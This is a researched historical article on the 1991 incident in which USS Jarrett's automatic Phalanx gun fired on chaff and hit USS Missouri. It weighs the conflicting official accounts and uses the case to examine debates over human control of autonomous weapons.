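# The USS Jarrett's Phalanx gun and the rounds that hit USS Missouri, 25 February 1991

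## The Phalanx gun and the missile attack

On 25 February 1991, in the last week of the Gulf War, an automatic Phalanx gun on the American frigate USS Jarrett fired a burst of 20 mm shells that hit the battleship USS Missouri. The two ships were off Kuwait. Iraqi troops had launched anti-ship missiles at the Missouri before dawn, and the Missouri had fired chaff, a cloud of radar-reflecting strips, to mislead incoming missiles. The Phalanx was set to fire without a human order, and according to the usual account, it locked on to the chaff.

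The Phalanx is the best-known close-in weapon system (CIWS), a type of weapon that shoots at missiles in the last seconds before they would hit a ship. It is meant to stop missiles that get past longer-range weapons. General Dynamics built it around the Vulcan, a six-barrelled aircraft cannon, and the US Navy approved it for production in 1978.

### How the gun chose a target

The gun, its ammunition drum, two radar antennas and the controlling computer all sit on one mount. The ship supplies electric power, cooling water and, for full operation, its compass heading. Because the gun needs so few connections, it can keep working aboard a damaged ship. It relies almost entirely on its own radar measurements.

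The search antenna sits inside the white dome that earned the gun the nickname R2-D2. It measures the bearing, range, speed, heading and height of each contact around the ship, and the computer puts the contact through several tests. The contact must be getting closer to the ship and be able to hit it. If the contact is not heading straight for the ship, the computer uses its course and speed to work out whether it could still turn and reach the ship. The contact's speed must also lie between a minimum and a maximum, which the operator can adjust within the system's limits.

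These tests do not establish whose side a contact is on. The Phalanx does not use identification friend or foe (IFF), the radio system through which friendly aircraft and ships answer a coded query. The tests also do not cover what lies beyond the target. The gun is effective to about 1,625 yards, but a shell that misses can travel about 6,000 yards, or nearly three nautical miles.

When a contact passes, the mount turns to face it and, at about 4.5 nautical miles (8 km), the tracking antenna takes over. This antenna is much more precise than the search antenna but covers a much smaller patch of sky. The gun fires when the computer calculates that the chance of a hit has peaked, usually at around one nautical mile. The radar then tracks both the shells and the target, and the mount adjusts its aim until the stream of shells meets the missile.

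The crew makes its main choices before the gun engages a target. It can leave the gun in standby, as the crew of the frigate USS Stark had done when two Iraqi missiles hit that ship in 1987. It can have the gun search and track but only recommend firing, so that an operator gives the order. Or it can select automatic engagement mode, in which the gun fires as soon as a contact meets the criteria. An operator can in principle stop the gun by taking it out of automatic mode. There is very little time to do so once it starts firing, because it typically fires a hundred or more shells at a target, the first hundred in two seconds.

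That last figure uses the rate of fire at the time, 3,000 rounds a minute, which the Los Angeles Times' *SHIELDING U.S. WARSHIPS* also gave in February 1991. Most modern descriptions give 4,500 a minute, the rate of later models. By February 1991, two versions were in service. The original, Block 0, held 989 rounds. Block 1, which dates from 1988, held 1,550 and had a better radar and computer. The Naval History and Heritage Command's official history of the frigate, *Jarrett (FFG-33)*, lists one Phalanx aboard but doesn't give the version, so its gun could have been either.

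### The time available

The missile fired at the Missouri was travelling at 605 knots, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command, or one nautical mile in just under six seconds. At that speed, a ship has about 27 seconds before impact when the tracking antenna takes over at 4.5 nautical miles, and about six seconds when the missile reaches the usual firing range of one nautical mile.

The gun cannot use all of those six seconds, because its shells take time to reach the missile. A Phalanx shell leaves the barrel at about 3,600 feet per second, and the missile approaches at 605 knots, or about 1,020 feet per second. The first shells fired at one nautical mile take about 1.3 seconds to reach the missile, which is then roughly 1,580 yards from the ship, only just inside the gun's effective range. Air resistance, which this calculation ignores, slows the shells and lets the missile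 get slightly closer. That leaves a little over four and a half seconds to correct the aim and break up the missile, and the later the shells hit, the closer to the ship the wreckage falls.

Twenty-seven seconds might give an alert operator time to check a contact with somebody else on the ship, but six would barely be enough to read a recommendation and press a button. Many missiles are also faster than 605 knots. The Navy bought Block 1 partly to defend against supersonic Soviet missiles, and one flying at twice the speed of sound would cross the last mile in under three seconds. The automatic mode is meant for attacks that leave too little time for a human decision. The crew decides earlier, when it switches the mode on, and whoever does that has to judge in advance what else the radar might detect.

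### Chaff

Chaff is a decoy for radar-guided missiles. An anti-ship missile of this kind finds its target with a small radar in its nose and steers towards whatever gives a suitable echo. The crew of the ship under attack fires cartridges from a launcher on deck, which on the Missouri was the Mark 36 SRBOC, a set of short mortar tubes. Each cartridge bursts in the air and scatters thousands of thin metal strips, which drift with the wind. With luck, the missile turns towards their echo instead of the ship's. Crews often fire flares at the same time, in case the missile homes on heat.

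A Los Angeles Times diagram of a warship's layered defences put chaff and electronic jamming at less than two miles from the ship and the Phalanx at one mile. A missile flying at 605 knots would cover the distance between them in about six seconds. Chaff and automatic guns are therefore likely to be used at the same time and in much the same airspace, and when several ships sail together, one ship's chaff can easily be within range of another ship's gun.

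### The attack

The coalition's ground offensive into Kuwait had begun at 04:00 on 24 February. The Navy's part was to feign a Marine landing on the coast so that the Iraqi divisions there would stay where they were. Cox (2021), in *H059.1 Desert Storm Part 2 (February 1991)*, written when he was the Navy's director of naval history, describes a much reduced version of the planned feint. The Missouri fired 133 shells from its 16-inch guns while staying in a small area a few miles offshore, the only water the minesweepers had had time to clear. A week earlier, mines had crippled the cruiser USS Princeton and blown a hole in the assault ship USS Tripoli.

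The battleship was therefore working in a confined space within reach of Iraq's coastal Silkworms, the Western name for a Chinese-made anti-ship missile. These had proved hard to destroy. On 16 February, Army helicopters operating from the Jarrett inspected a Silkworm site that Navy aircraft had bombed and found the missiles intact. Carrier jets bombed the site again, but at least one missile survived, and a helicopter destroyed it with a missile. The battery that fired on the 25th had stayed hidden until then.

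The Missouri depended heavily on its escorts for protection. Battleships of its class could not carry the Sea Sparrow anti-aircraft missile because its launchers could not withstand the shock of the main guns, according to *Battlewagon in the anti-ship missile age, 29 years ago today*, a post on the military history blog Last Stand on Zombie Island. That left the ship with decoys, shoulder-fired Stinger missiles and four Phalanx guns, all short-range. The Naval History and Heritage Command lists the escorts as the Jarrett, the British destroyer HMS Gloucester and the British frigate HMS London.

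Official accounts disagree about the ships' location and the date. The Department of Defense's *TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents*, part of a later investigation into depleted uranium, says they were shelling Faylakah Island, north-east of Kuwait City. The Missouri had bombarded that island on 23 February, and the investigators may have confused the two operations. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Missouri III (BB-63)* dates the whole episode, including the firing of 133 shells, to the 23rd. The best evidence on the date is the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Appendix H*, a digest of the daily situation reports sent to the head of the Navy during the war. Its compilers warn that first reports contain errors, but each entry gives the position at 06:00 local time, and the one for 25 February puts the Missouri 12 miles off Kuwait City just after a missile attack. That fits a launch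 shortly before five that morning and is hard to reconcile with one two days earlier.

At about 04:52 the crew of an A-6 attack aircraft saw two plumes rise from al-Fintas, on the coast south of Kuwait City, according to The War Zone's article *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video*. One of the two Silkworm missiles fell into the sea, by most accounts soon after launch. But according to the U.S. Navy's summary report of 15 May 1991 (copy on a Department of Defense website), it came down between the Missouri and the Jarrett, which would mean that it flew most of the way.

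The other missile continued toward the ships, 375 feet above the water. If it flew about 12 nautical miles, the whole flight would have taken about 70 seconds. The first report called it only a "possible Silkworm" because the ships' receivers had not picked up any radar signal from it.

An officer aboard the Missouri ordered the crew over the loudspeakers to brace for shock. The battleship fired its decoys, and the crew switched its four Phalanxes from standby to automatic. The Jarrett and a Seahawk helicopter also launched chaff, flares and other decoys. None of the Phalanxes fired at the missile. The War Zone reports that it was out of range of the Jarrett's gun. It is less clear why the Missouri's four did not fire, since the missile passed much closer to them.

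HMS Gloucester fired two Sea Darts, its long-range anti-aircraft missiles. Commander John Tighe of the Royal Navy told reporters that the ship launched them less than 50 seconds after its radar detected the attack, and that one scored a direct hit. Last Stand on Zombie Island quotes the Associated Press report and adds that the Silkworm came down about 700 yards from the Missouri. The Battleship Missouri Memorial's *The Gulf War* calls this the first time an anti-aircraft missile destroyed an enemy missile in combat at sea.

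Accounts differ on whether the Sea Darts saved the battleship. According to the Navy's report of May 1991, the Silkworm was heading straight for the Missouri when they intercepted it. Cox, writing thirty years later, says it had already passed its closest point to the ship, perhaps because jamming or chaff had deflected it. According to the caption to a Navy painting, the Naval History and Heritage Command's *USS Missouri under Attack by Iraqi Silkworm*, flares and chaff did confuse the missile, which crossed close astern before Gloucester shot it down. It seems more likely that the missile had already passed the ship. If so, the decoys may well have worked, and the crews had good reason to fire more of them at the next alarm.

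The Missouri then launched a Pioneer, a small unmanned aircraft with a camera, which found the battery. The battleship fired about thirty 16-inch shells at the battery and knocked it out, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's history of the Jarrett. The command's chronology *February 1991* credits Navy aircraft instead, and Tighe also spoke of an air attack on the site. HistoryCentral's chronology of naval aviation, which again gives the date as 23 February, lists the aircraft as coming from the carrier America. Both shells and bombs may have hit the site.

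### The burst

The accounts disagree most about when the Jarrett's gun fired. The Department of Defense says it fired "during the engagement" with the Silkworm missiles. The Missouri had fired one or more bundles of chaff, and the frigate Jarrett, two to three miles off the Missouri's port side, had its Phalanx in automatic engagement mode.

The War Zone places the Phalanx firing hours after the missile attack, during a false alarm. By the afternoon HMS Gloucester had left, and the Missouri was still shelling the shore, accompanied by the Jarrett, the British destroyer HMS Exeter and the minesweeper HMS Atherstone. When Iraqi troops dynamited an oil well, Exeter's crew saw the smoke and warned the other ships that a missile was probably coming. The Missouri's sailors braced for a second time, and the ship fired chaff, which came down between it and the Jarrett.

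Which version is right affects what the incident is an example of. In the Department's version, a real missile was in the air, or had been moments before, and the gun was doing its job in the conditions for which the Navy had bought it. In the afternoon version, there was no missile, and a mistaken warning from another ship led to the firing. It is the more specific account, and the footage does show a second alarm, with men pulling on gas masks. But the footage was shot in a compartment deep inside the battleship, so it cannot show when the Jarrett fired. The Department's investigators were interested in uranium and had little reason to check the hour, and they seem to have got the ships' positions wrong. The afternoon version seems somewhat more likely, but it is not established.

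The accounts agree that the Jarrett's Phalanx was in automatic mode and that the Missouri was two to three miles away, near the maximum range of a 20 mm shell. The Missouri's chaff was in the air, and the Phalanx turned towards it and fired.

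## What hit the Missouri, and why the gun fired

The Missouri's executive officer, its second-in-command, estimated that four of the Jarrett's shells hit the battleship. They struck a bulkhead, an upright steel wall, above the deck where Japan formally surrendered in 1945. Three had lost most of their energy and bounced off, leaving dents. The fourth went through the thin upper part of the bulkhead and a guest berth. The crew never recovered it, and the officer thought it had probably fallen into the sea. The shells caused no casualties.

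This account comes from Tab H, an annex to the Department of Defense's December 2000 report on depleted uranium, a dense, slightly radioactive metal that American forces used in armour-piercing ammunition. The investigators wanted to know which veterans might have breathed in uranium dust or have fragments in their bodies, so they needed to know where the rounds went and who was nearby. They included the Jarrett because the Phalanx could fire uranium rounds, although they could not confirm that it had done so here. They were not investigating why the gun fired, and wrote only that it had malfunctioned "for some reason".

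### What the official account rests on

For this incident, the endnotes of the Department of Defense report cite only an interview with the executive officer on 23 January 1998, nearly seven years after the event, and page 5 of a Pentagon news release dated 13 August 1991. They cite nobody from the Jarrett. This is thin sourcing by the report's own standards. For a single Bradley, an armoured troop carrier that an American tank hit by mistake at Jalibah airfield, the investigators cite six interviews with the men aboard and a technical survey of the damage.

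The news release was part of a larger announcement. According to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Friendly Fire’ Toll in Gulf Is Raised to 35 Americans*, the Pentagon had counted 28 incidents in which American forces fired on their own side. On 16 August, Stars and Stripes (1991) printed a list that gave each incident a line or two. According to the entry for 25 February, the Jarrett fired at "a chaff rocket" from the Missouri and caused superficial damage, with no casualties. The entry does not mention the Phalanx, automatic engagement mode or a malfunction.

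The executive officer is therefore the likely source for Tab H's claims that the gun was in automatic mode and that it malfunctioned. He was aboard the Missouri, so he could inspect the dents, but he could not see the control panel of a gun two or three miles away. He must have heard about the mode and the malfunction from somebody else or worked them out for himself. He may well have been right about the mode, because the Jarrett's crew had reasons to be nervous. Iraq had fired missiles at these ships that day, and an American anti-radar missile may have landed close to the frigate the day before, according to the list in Stars and Stripes.

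The reported distance fits the damage. Two to three nautical miles is about 4,050 to 6,080 yards, and a Phalanx shell can travel about 6,000. Any shell that reached the Missouri would have been slow, which is why most only dented the steel. The position of the hits is harder to explain. The surrender deck is on the Missouri's starboard side, while Tab H puts the Jarrett off the port side. Shells from port could still have struck a forward-facing bulkhead if the Missouri's bow was pointing partly towards the Jarrett. Alternatively, the officer or the people who wrote up his interview may have mixed up the two sides.

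### The injured sailor

In some later accounts, flying debris struck a sailor in the neck and caused minor injuries. These accounts also describe the fourth shell lodging in an interior passageway, whereas the executive officer thought it had gone into the sea. The two versions probably come from different witnesses.

The accounts that report an injury cite two sources for the incident: the record of the Department's 1998 interview with the executive officer, and *Battleship Missouri: An Illustrated History* (1996), by the naval historian Paul Stillwell. The interview is probably not the source of the injury claim, since the investigators used it to write an account with no casualties. The injured sailor therefore probably first appeared in print in Stillwell's book, five years after the event.

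There are good reasons to doubt the injury. On 14 August 1991, Stars and Stripes quoted a Pentagon statement that the war's one ship-to-ship incident had caused no casualties, and the later investigators came to the same conclusion. When they investigated an American aircraft's strafing of a Marine convoy on 24 January 1991, they recorded wounds as small as a punctured forearm and a tiny fragment in a man's wrist. Years after the strafing, they contacted one of the two wounded men to ask about his medical checks. A sailor injured by a Phalanx round, even indirectly, was the kind of person they were looking for, but the executive officer apparently did not mention one.

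However, the two official statements are not independent, because the investigators relied partly on the 1991 release. The ship's medical staff could have treated a cut on the neck within minutes, without anyone reporting it to Washington. The executive officer might not have heard of it, or might have forgotten it by 1998. It is also hard to see why anybody would invent such a minor injury. A slight injury is quite possible, but unconfirmed. It is safer to say that the burst killed nobody and that there is no report of a serious injury.

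### Whether the Navy investigated

There is no public sign of a formal Navy investigation into the firing. The August 1991 news release *Military Probes Friendly Fire Incidents* is about the Pentagon's review of friendly fire across the whole war. Most of those incidents were on land, and much of the new evidence came from the chemical traces that American munitions leave on what they hit, which can show whose shell struck a tank but not why a gun fired.

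The Navy's own publications are not much help either. The U.S. Navy's summary report of May 1991 describes the missile attack but not the burst. The Naval History and Heritage Command's history of the Jarrett gives the Silkworm's height and speed and names the frigate's captain, Commander William L. Snyder, but it also leaves out the burst.

The uranium report's endnotes cite the Army's formal investigation and accident report for the July 1991 fire that destroyed American tanks and ammunition at Doha, Kuwait. They cite nothing comparable for the Jarrett. Perhaps no Navy report existed, or perhaps the Department's investigators did not look for one because the cause of the firing did not matter to them.

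Someone probably asked questions, because a frigate had just hit the battleship it was protecting. Its captain would normally have to explain that to his superiors and have technicians check the gun. But this is an inference, and no findings are public, so any statement that the Navy "found" a particular cause goes beyond the evidence.

### Chaff as the target

The simplest explanation is that the Phalanx mistook the chaff for a missile. Every account that names a target says it was chaff, including the Pentagon's list from less than six months after the event. The gun evaluated targets by their radar echoes, and chaff is made to produce such echoes.

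This also explains how the Missouri was hit without being the target. The battleship was moving slowly around a small patch of water cleared of mines and could not have met the gun's minimum speed for a target. Shells fired at chaff keep going because they meet almost nothing solid. In The War Zone's account, the chaff came down between the two ships, so the Missouri would have been behind the target and, at two to three miles, just about within reach of the shells.

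However, drifting chaff should have been too slow to pass the gun's tests. Even if a 20-knot wind had blown the cloud straight at the Jarrett while the frigate steamed towards it at 29 knots, about its top speed, the two would have closed at 49 knots, roughly a twelfth of the speed of the Silkworm that morning. A minimum speed low enough for the gun to engage the chaff would also have let it engage most helicopters. No account gives the minimum set on the Jarrett.

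An unburst chaff cartridge moves much faster than a chaff cloud. The Pentagon's phrase "chaff rocket" may be a loose description of a cloud, but if it is accurate, the gun could have detected a cartridge. The Missouri's launchers fired cartridges out to the side, and one fired to port would have flown towards the Jarrett for a few seconds and might have met both the speed test and the closing test.

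Range is a problem for this explanation. A cartridge in flight would still have been fairly close to the Missouri, and so perhaps two miles or more from the Jarrett, but the gun usually fired at targets about one mile away. A 20-knot wind carries chaff about 11 yards a second. If the ships were two nautical miles apart, a cloud that started beside the Missouri would have taken about three and a half minutes to drift within the gun's effective range of 1,625 yards, and by then it would have been moving no faster than the wind.

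So the chaff was probably never fast enough and close enough at the same time, but this doesn't rule the explanation out. If the ships were two nautical miles apart and the chaff was halfway between them, it was about one nautical mile from the Jarrett, the usual firing distance, and only its speed needs explaining. A chaff cloud is also hard for radar to measure because it spreads and changes shape, and several cartridges that burst one after another can look like a single moving object. The computer might therefore have calculated a speed that nothing in the air had.

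In that case the gun could have been working properly, and the error would lie in its design or in a minimum speed that somebody had set too low. No direct evidence supports either explanation, but both are consistent with the accounts.

### A malfunction

Tab H combines two explanations, that the gun malfunctioned and that it fired at the chaff. A malfunction would solve the puzzle about speed and range, since a computer that misread either could have accepted a target it should have rejected.

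The evidence for a fault is weaker than the word "malfunctioned" suggests. An earlier version of the Department of Defense's *TAB H* says that the gun "experienced an anomaly" that caused it to fire. An anomaly can be any unexpected behaviour, including that of a machine in working order in a situation its designers had not foreseen, while a malfunction implies that something broke or failed. The earlier version already includes the executive officer's recollections, and the final version cites nothing more recent about the incident, so the investigators seem to have changed the wording without learning anything new about the gun.

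No account mentions a faulty part, a test or a repair. The Pentagon's August 1991 list uses the word "malfunctioned" for another incident, in which a Maverick missile from an American aircraft hit a Marine vehicle and killed seven men, but it does not blame equipment for the Jarrett incident. This is only weak evidence against a fault, because the list's entries are so short.

The best argument for a malfunction is that the Missouri's own four Phalanx guns were in automatic mode during the morning attack and did not fire, even with chaff in the air nearby. If the Jarrett's gun fired at chaff when those four did not, that suggests a fault in the Jarrett's gun.

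But the five guns faced different situations. The Missouri launched its chaff away from itself, so its Phalanxes should have rejected the cartridges as moving away, but the cartridges could have been approaching the Jarrett. The Missouri's guns did not fire at the Silkworm either, although it came much closer to them than to the Jarrett's gun, so their failure to fire is not clear proof that they were classifying targets correctly. And if The War Zone is right that the burst came in the afternoon, the comparison is between two alarms hours apart, and there is no record of what mode the Missouri's guns were in during the second.

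The Jarrett's own gun might be a better comparison. If the burst came in the afternoon, the gun had not fired during the morning attack, when chaff from both ships was in the air. Its mode during that attack is not on record. If it was already in automatic, it did not fire at chaff before dawn but did later in the day. An intermittent fault could explain the difference, as could a change in the wind, the distance between the ships or the settings.

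People are also quick to blame the machine. In 1996 a Phalanx on a Japanese warship shot down an American attack aircraft during an exercise. The first explanation was a mechanical failure, according to The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane*, but the cause turned out to be human error. In the Jarrett's case, no later explanation was made public, so "malfunctioned" may be only the first explanation that people on the Missouri heard.

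According to both versions of Tab H, the gun was in automatic mode, and no account suggests that anyone aboard the Jarrett fired it by hand. In that mode, it most likely accepted an echo from the Missouri's chaff as a target. The cause could have been a fault, a setting or the ordinary limits of its radar, and the published evidence does not clearly favour any of them.

### Records that could settle the matter

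The Jarrett's deck log, the running record that every Navy ship keeps, should give the time of the burst, which would show whether there was a real missile in the air. Any surviving records from the frigate's combat information centre, where the crew follows radar contacts and controls the weapons, might also give the gun's mode, its speed limits and the distance to the Missouri. Researchers could then use these details and the wind from the deck log to check whether drifting chaff could have met the gun's criteria.

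The Jarrett also filed a yearly activity report, and the one for 1991 is on the Naval History and Heritage Command's page for the ship's records, *Jarrett (FFG-33) I* (2020). Such reports are usually short summaries, so it is more likely to help with the date and time than with the cause. The place to look for the injury is the Missouri's medical log, along with any damage report that lists the holes and dents.

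The gun's maintenance records are the most likely place to find the cause. If technicians replaced a failed part in the days after 25 February, Tab H was right to call the firing a malfunction. If they found nothing wrong and the crew raised the minimum speed instead, the gun probably worked as designed.

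## What the incident is used to argue about autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without further human action once someone has switched them on. Specialists who debate these weapons seem to cite the Jarrett only rarely. The incident seems an obvious example for them to use, because an automatic gun fired without an order and hit a ship on its own side.

### Where the incident appears

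The story appears mainly in naval history and on Wikipedia. Navy Matters (2016), a naval blog, quotes the Wikipedia version as an example of friendly fire from ships' close-range defences, alongside the 1989 accident that killed an officer on USS Iwo Jima.

The passage that the blog quotes describes the ships as "thought to be under attack" by a Silkworm and places HMS Exeter with them. Both details fit the afternoon's false alarm rather than the real missile attack, which is when the Department of Defense says the burst was fired. Writers who rely on Wikipedia and those who rely on the Department may therefore be describing two different events without realising it. The passage also goes straight from the Missouri's chaff to the Jarrett's gun, which makes the chaff seem an established cause, though it is only the most likely target. Retellings that add the sailor's neck injury repeat a claim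 that the Pentagon's account contradicts.

Research on autonomous weapons mostly uses cases other than the Jarrett incident. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016), one of the main studies of accidents with such weapons, was written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and mentions neither the Jarrett nor the Phalanx. Its main military example is the Patriot, an American anti-aircraft missile system that shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) lists the Phalanx among 28 air defence systems, but its case studies are the Patriot and three airliners, including Iran Air 655, which the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down in 1988.

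Writers cite the Patriot and Iran Air 655 more often than the Jarrett incident because people died and official investigators reported on what went wrong. The Patriot killed three airmen in 2003, and 290 passengers and crew died on Iran Air 655 in 1988. The Jarrett's rounds only damaged some steel, and there are no public findings on why the gun fired.

The main positions on autonomous weapons are general and were developed with weapons other than the Phalanx in mind, but they lead to quite different interpretations of what happened off Kuwait.

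### The case against fixed criteria

Scharre calls automatic systems "brittle". They do exactly what their designers programmed, whether or not that suits the situation. They may do better than a person in the conditions the designers planned for but fail badly outside them. He gives the example of eight F-22 fighters whose computers shut down when the planes first crossed the international date line. The designers knew the date line existed, but their tests had not revealed what the software would do there.

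A critic can say much the same about the Jarrett. The Phalanx's designers knew about chaff, since the ships that carried the gun also fired chaff. But they may not have planned for a second ship firing chaff that was at the right distance to look like a target, while that ship was behind the chaff and within the gun's range.

Scharre also draws on Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents" in high-risk technologies. In a complicated system with little slack, small failures combine in ways that nobody can list beforehand, so accidents may be rare but are inevitable over a long enough time. The afternoon version of the burst fits this theory well, because none of the steps, from the mistaken warning to the chaff and the gun in automatic mode, would have put rounds into the battleship by itself.

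Scharre worries most about how much harm a weapon can do between the moment it starts to fail and the moment somebody stops it. He calls this its damage potential, which depends on the weapon's power, speed, reach and ammunition. At 3,000 rounds a minute, a Block 0 Phalanx would empty a full drum in about 20 seconds and a Block 1 in about 31. If an operator took five seconds to understand what was happening and switch the gun off, it would already have fired 250 rounds. Scharre compares this kind of supervision to giving an inattentive passenger a steering wheel in a self-driving car at motorway speed, which he calls "merely the illusion of control".

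Campaigners and many governments want a rule that people must keep "meaningful human control" over the use of force. Bode and Watts argue that this control has already become meaningless in some air defence targeting decisions, because designers have automated one task after another and left the operator to watch a screen. They put the reaction time of several close-range systems in automatic mode at around six seconds, from detecting a target to engaging it, and doubt that anyone can deliberate about a target in that time.

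Bode and Watts's larger concern is the precedent set by guns like the Phalanx. Navies have used them since around 1980 without much public argument, and Bode and Watts think this has led governments to accept a very small role for the operator. Some members of the American armed forces also want more human control, including a serving major, DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*.

### The case for a supervised gun

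Scharre sees clear value in some autonomous weapons, namely automatic defences against missiles and rockets, because an attack with many missiles at once could overwhelm human operators. By his count, at least 30 countries have such defences. He stresses that they protect ships, bases and vehicles with people inside, and that they fire at objects, not people. He also stresses that the crew is close enough to physically disable the weapon if the software goes wrong. The Phalanx matches this description, although he does not name it.

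The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a treaty against autonomous weapons, has come to a similar view. In a 2020 paper that Bode and Watts quote, it concluded that the Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome "seem to function within the bounds of meaningful human control", because they work within tight limits in fairly controlled surroundings, shoot at munitions, and give a person the chance to override them. Bode and Watts included both systems in their catalogue partly because of such reassurances.

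American policy also treats defensive weapons like the Phalanx differently from most other autonomous weapons. The Department of Defense issued its rules, Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and updated them in January 2023. Tech4Humanity Lab's *Automating Death* (2025) quotes the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention" by an operator. A Phalanx in automatic mode meets that definition. The directive requires senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before the military uses them. But the 2023 text exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend a crewed ship or base against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they target objects, not people.

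The exemption covers only the senior review. According to *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020), which describes the earlier version, the directive also requires a legal review, rigorous checks of hardware and software, realistic tests, and proper training and procedures. The directive came two decades after the Jarrett's burst, but the Department of Defense already required legal reviews and operational tests of new weapons in 1991. Whether such checks could have revealed the Jarrett's problem depends on what counts as a realistic test. Trials with one ship and one target drone would not have shown how the gun responded to another ship's chaff. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes certification before the government awards a contract, so that officials know where a weapon is most likely to fail.

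People who hold this view think the remedy for an accident like the Jarrett's is better procedure. CNA (2018), a research organisation that works for the US Navy, recommends that governments worry less about the exact form of human control and more about preventing attacks on the wrong target. The obvious measure off Kuwait was a safe firing sector, a range of bearings in which the gun may not shoot. The Missouri, 887 feet long, took up about four degrees of the horizon when seen from the side at two nautical miles, so even a generous margin would have left the Jarrett's gun free to fire in almost every direction.

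A no-fire sector has to move as the ships do, and it leaves a gap in the defence. If the Missouri was between the Jarrett and the coast, the gap would have been on the side missiles were most likely to come from. Coordination has fewer drawbacks. The Missouri could have warned its escorts before it fired chaff, or the ships could have agreed which of them would keep its gun in automatic mode. Neither would have been easy during an alarm, and there is no public record of what arrangements the ships had.

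C-RAM, the American system for shooting down rockets and mortar shells over military bases, uses a land version of the Phalanx. According to Scharre, it automatically marks a no-fire sector around each friendly aircraft, and an operator must still confirm every target. This weakens the claim that such a gun must fire without a human order to work. It also supports the defenders' view that engineers can make the gun much safer without giving it up.

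### Whether the automation caused the accident

If the Jarrett's gun was in automatic mode, as the Department of Defense reports, automation was a cause of the burst, since nobody ordered the gun to fire. Critics and defenders of autonomous weapons disagree about whether it was the most important cause.

A critic would argue that, whether the gun was faulty, badly set or working as designed, it fired automatically at something a person might have recognised as harmless. Defenders would point out that people chose the mode, the minimum speed for a target and the distance between the ships, and that somebody on the Missouri ordered the chaff. *Machine Failing* (2024) traces military accidents further back, to the way armed forces buy weapons and develop their software. It criticises theories of accidents that look only at complexity or at the organisation using the weapon.

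People also hit their own side without automation. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* discusses the American F-15s that shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994, an accident in which one government investigation counted 130 human errors. A fair judgment of the Phalanx would compare how often the automatic gun and a human gunner fire at the wrong thing. Scharre's figures for the Patriot show how much such a comparison depends on what one counts. Two of the Patriot's 11 engagements in 2003 were against friendly aircraft, a rate of 18 per cent that Army investigators called unacceptable. But coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties in that campaign, so the Patriot's radars had millions of chances to make the same mistake. There is no comparable public count of the hours the Phalanx spent in automatic mode near other ships in 1991.

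### Whether a person could have prevented it

A fast missile leaves no time for an operator to decide whether to fire, which is the usual defence of automatic mode. The target of the Jarrett's gun may have been slow enough to allow a decision. A cloud of chaff would have taken more than a minute to cover one nautical mile, even with a strong wind behind it and the frigate steaming towards it at full speed. If the gun had only been allowed to recommend firing, an operator could have noticed that the contact was slow and that the Missouri lay beyond it.

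This assumes that the operator's display was accurate. If the computer had calculated the wrong speed, the operator would have seen what looked like a fast incoming missile, and most people with perhaps six seconds to decide would have fired.

That is roughly what happened in the first of the Patriot shootdowns. The system misclassified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, and its equipment for recognising friendly aircraft failed. The system was in a mode that required human approval, which the operator gave. Army researchers blamed automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine too readily. In the second shootdown, the crew responded to a false missile track by bringing the battery to "ready", either unaware or forgetting that it was set to fire automatically. John Hawley, writing for CNAS (2017), called the causes "a complex mix of human and machine failures".

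Iran Air 655 is the usual example of the opposite mistake. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) says that the Vincennes's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner and the crew rejected the identification. That probably overstates what Aegis did. The Pentagon's investigators, whom Bode and Watts cite, found that Aegis could not tell one type of aircraft from another. It did correctly show that the plane was climbing, while the captain was told that it was descending. In either version, having people with the power to decide did not save the airliner.

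Bode and Watts argue that the person at the controls must understand how the system picks targets, know what is happening around it, and be able to question its choice. The Jarrett's crew could have met the first two conditions, since they could have known that the gun ignored identification signals and could presumably see a battleship two miles away. But in automatic mode they could not question the gun's choice of target before it started to fire, and could at most intervene afterwards.

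Governments do not always describe human control of these weapons clearly. In 2014 Lord Astor of Hever, answering for the British Ministry of Defence, told Parliament that even with the Phalanx "a human is required to authorise weapons release". In automatic mode, that can only refer to the decision to switch the mode on. Anyone who counts this as authorisation will say that a person was in control of the Jarrett's gun. That person could have prevented the accident, but only by deciding beforehand that the missile threat did not justify automatic mode. Few officers would have decided that with missiles in the air that morning, and remembering that the Stark's gun had been in standby when missiles hit the ship.

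### Whether the lesson carries over to newer weapons

A sceptic can object that the discussion relies on a poor example. The cause of the burst is unknown, and the gun was a product of the 1970s and 1980s that applied a few rules about speed and direction. Many newer systems use machine learning, in which a computer works out its own rules from large numbers of examples.

Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, explain how rule-based systems and machine learning fail differently, though their subject is nuclear weapons. Rule-based systems are often reliable in predictable settings but do poorly in new ones, because they can only follow the rules they have. With machine learning, an enemy can feed a system false data that it misidentifies with high confidence, or corrupt the examples from which it learns. Scharre describes an experiment in which neural networks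 labelled pictures that looked like static or wavy lines as animals, with more than 99.6 per cent confidence. An engineer with the right records could probably work out why a Phalanx accepted a particular echo, but it would be much harder to explain why a neural network labelled static as an animal.

The Jarrett incident cannot show how a learning system would fail, or how often. It may even overstate the risk, since a better sensor might recognise chaff. In its *Statement at United Nations CCW Expert Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), CNAS similarly warned against basing a ban on the current state of technology, because technology improves.

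The incident also gives little support to Scharre's worst case, in which many identical weapons fail at once because they share a flaw. Only one of the five Phalanxes on the two ships is known to have fired at the wrong target, although the other four may have had the same flaw and not been in the situation that exposed it.

Some of the lesson also applies to a gun with a neural network, because it does not depend on how the computer recognises a target. Whoever switches on a fast automatic weapon has to decide in advance what it may shoot at, and can correct a mistake only after the first shots. Chaff also resembles the false data that fools neural networks, since both exploit how a sensor works and can mislead friendly systems as well as enemy ones.

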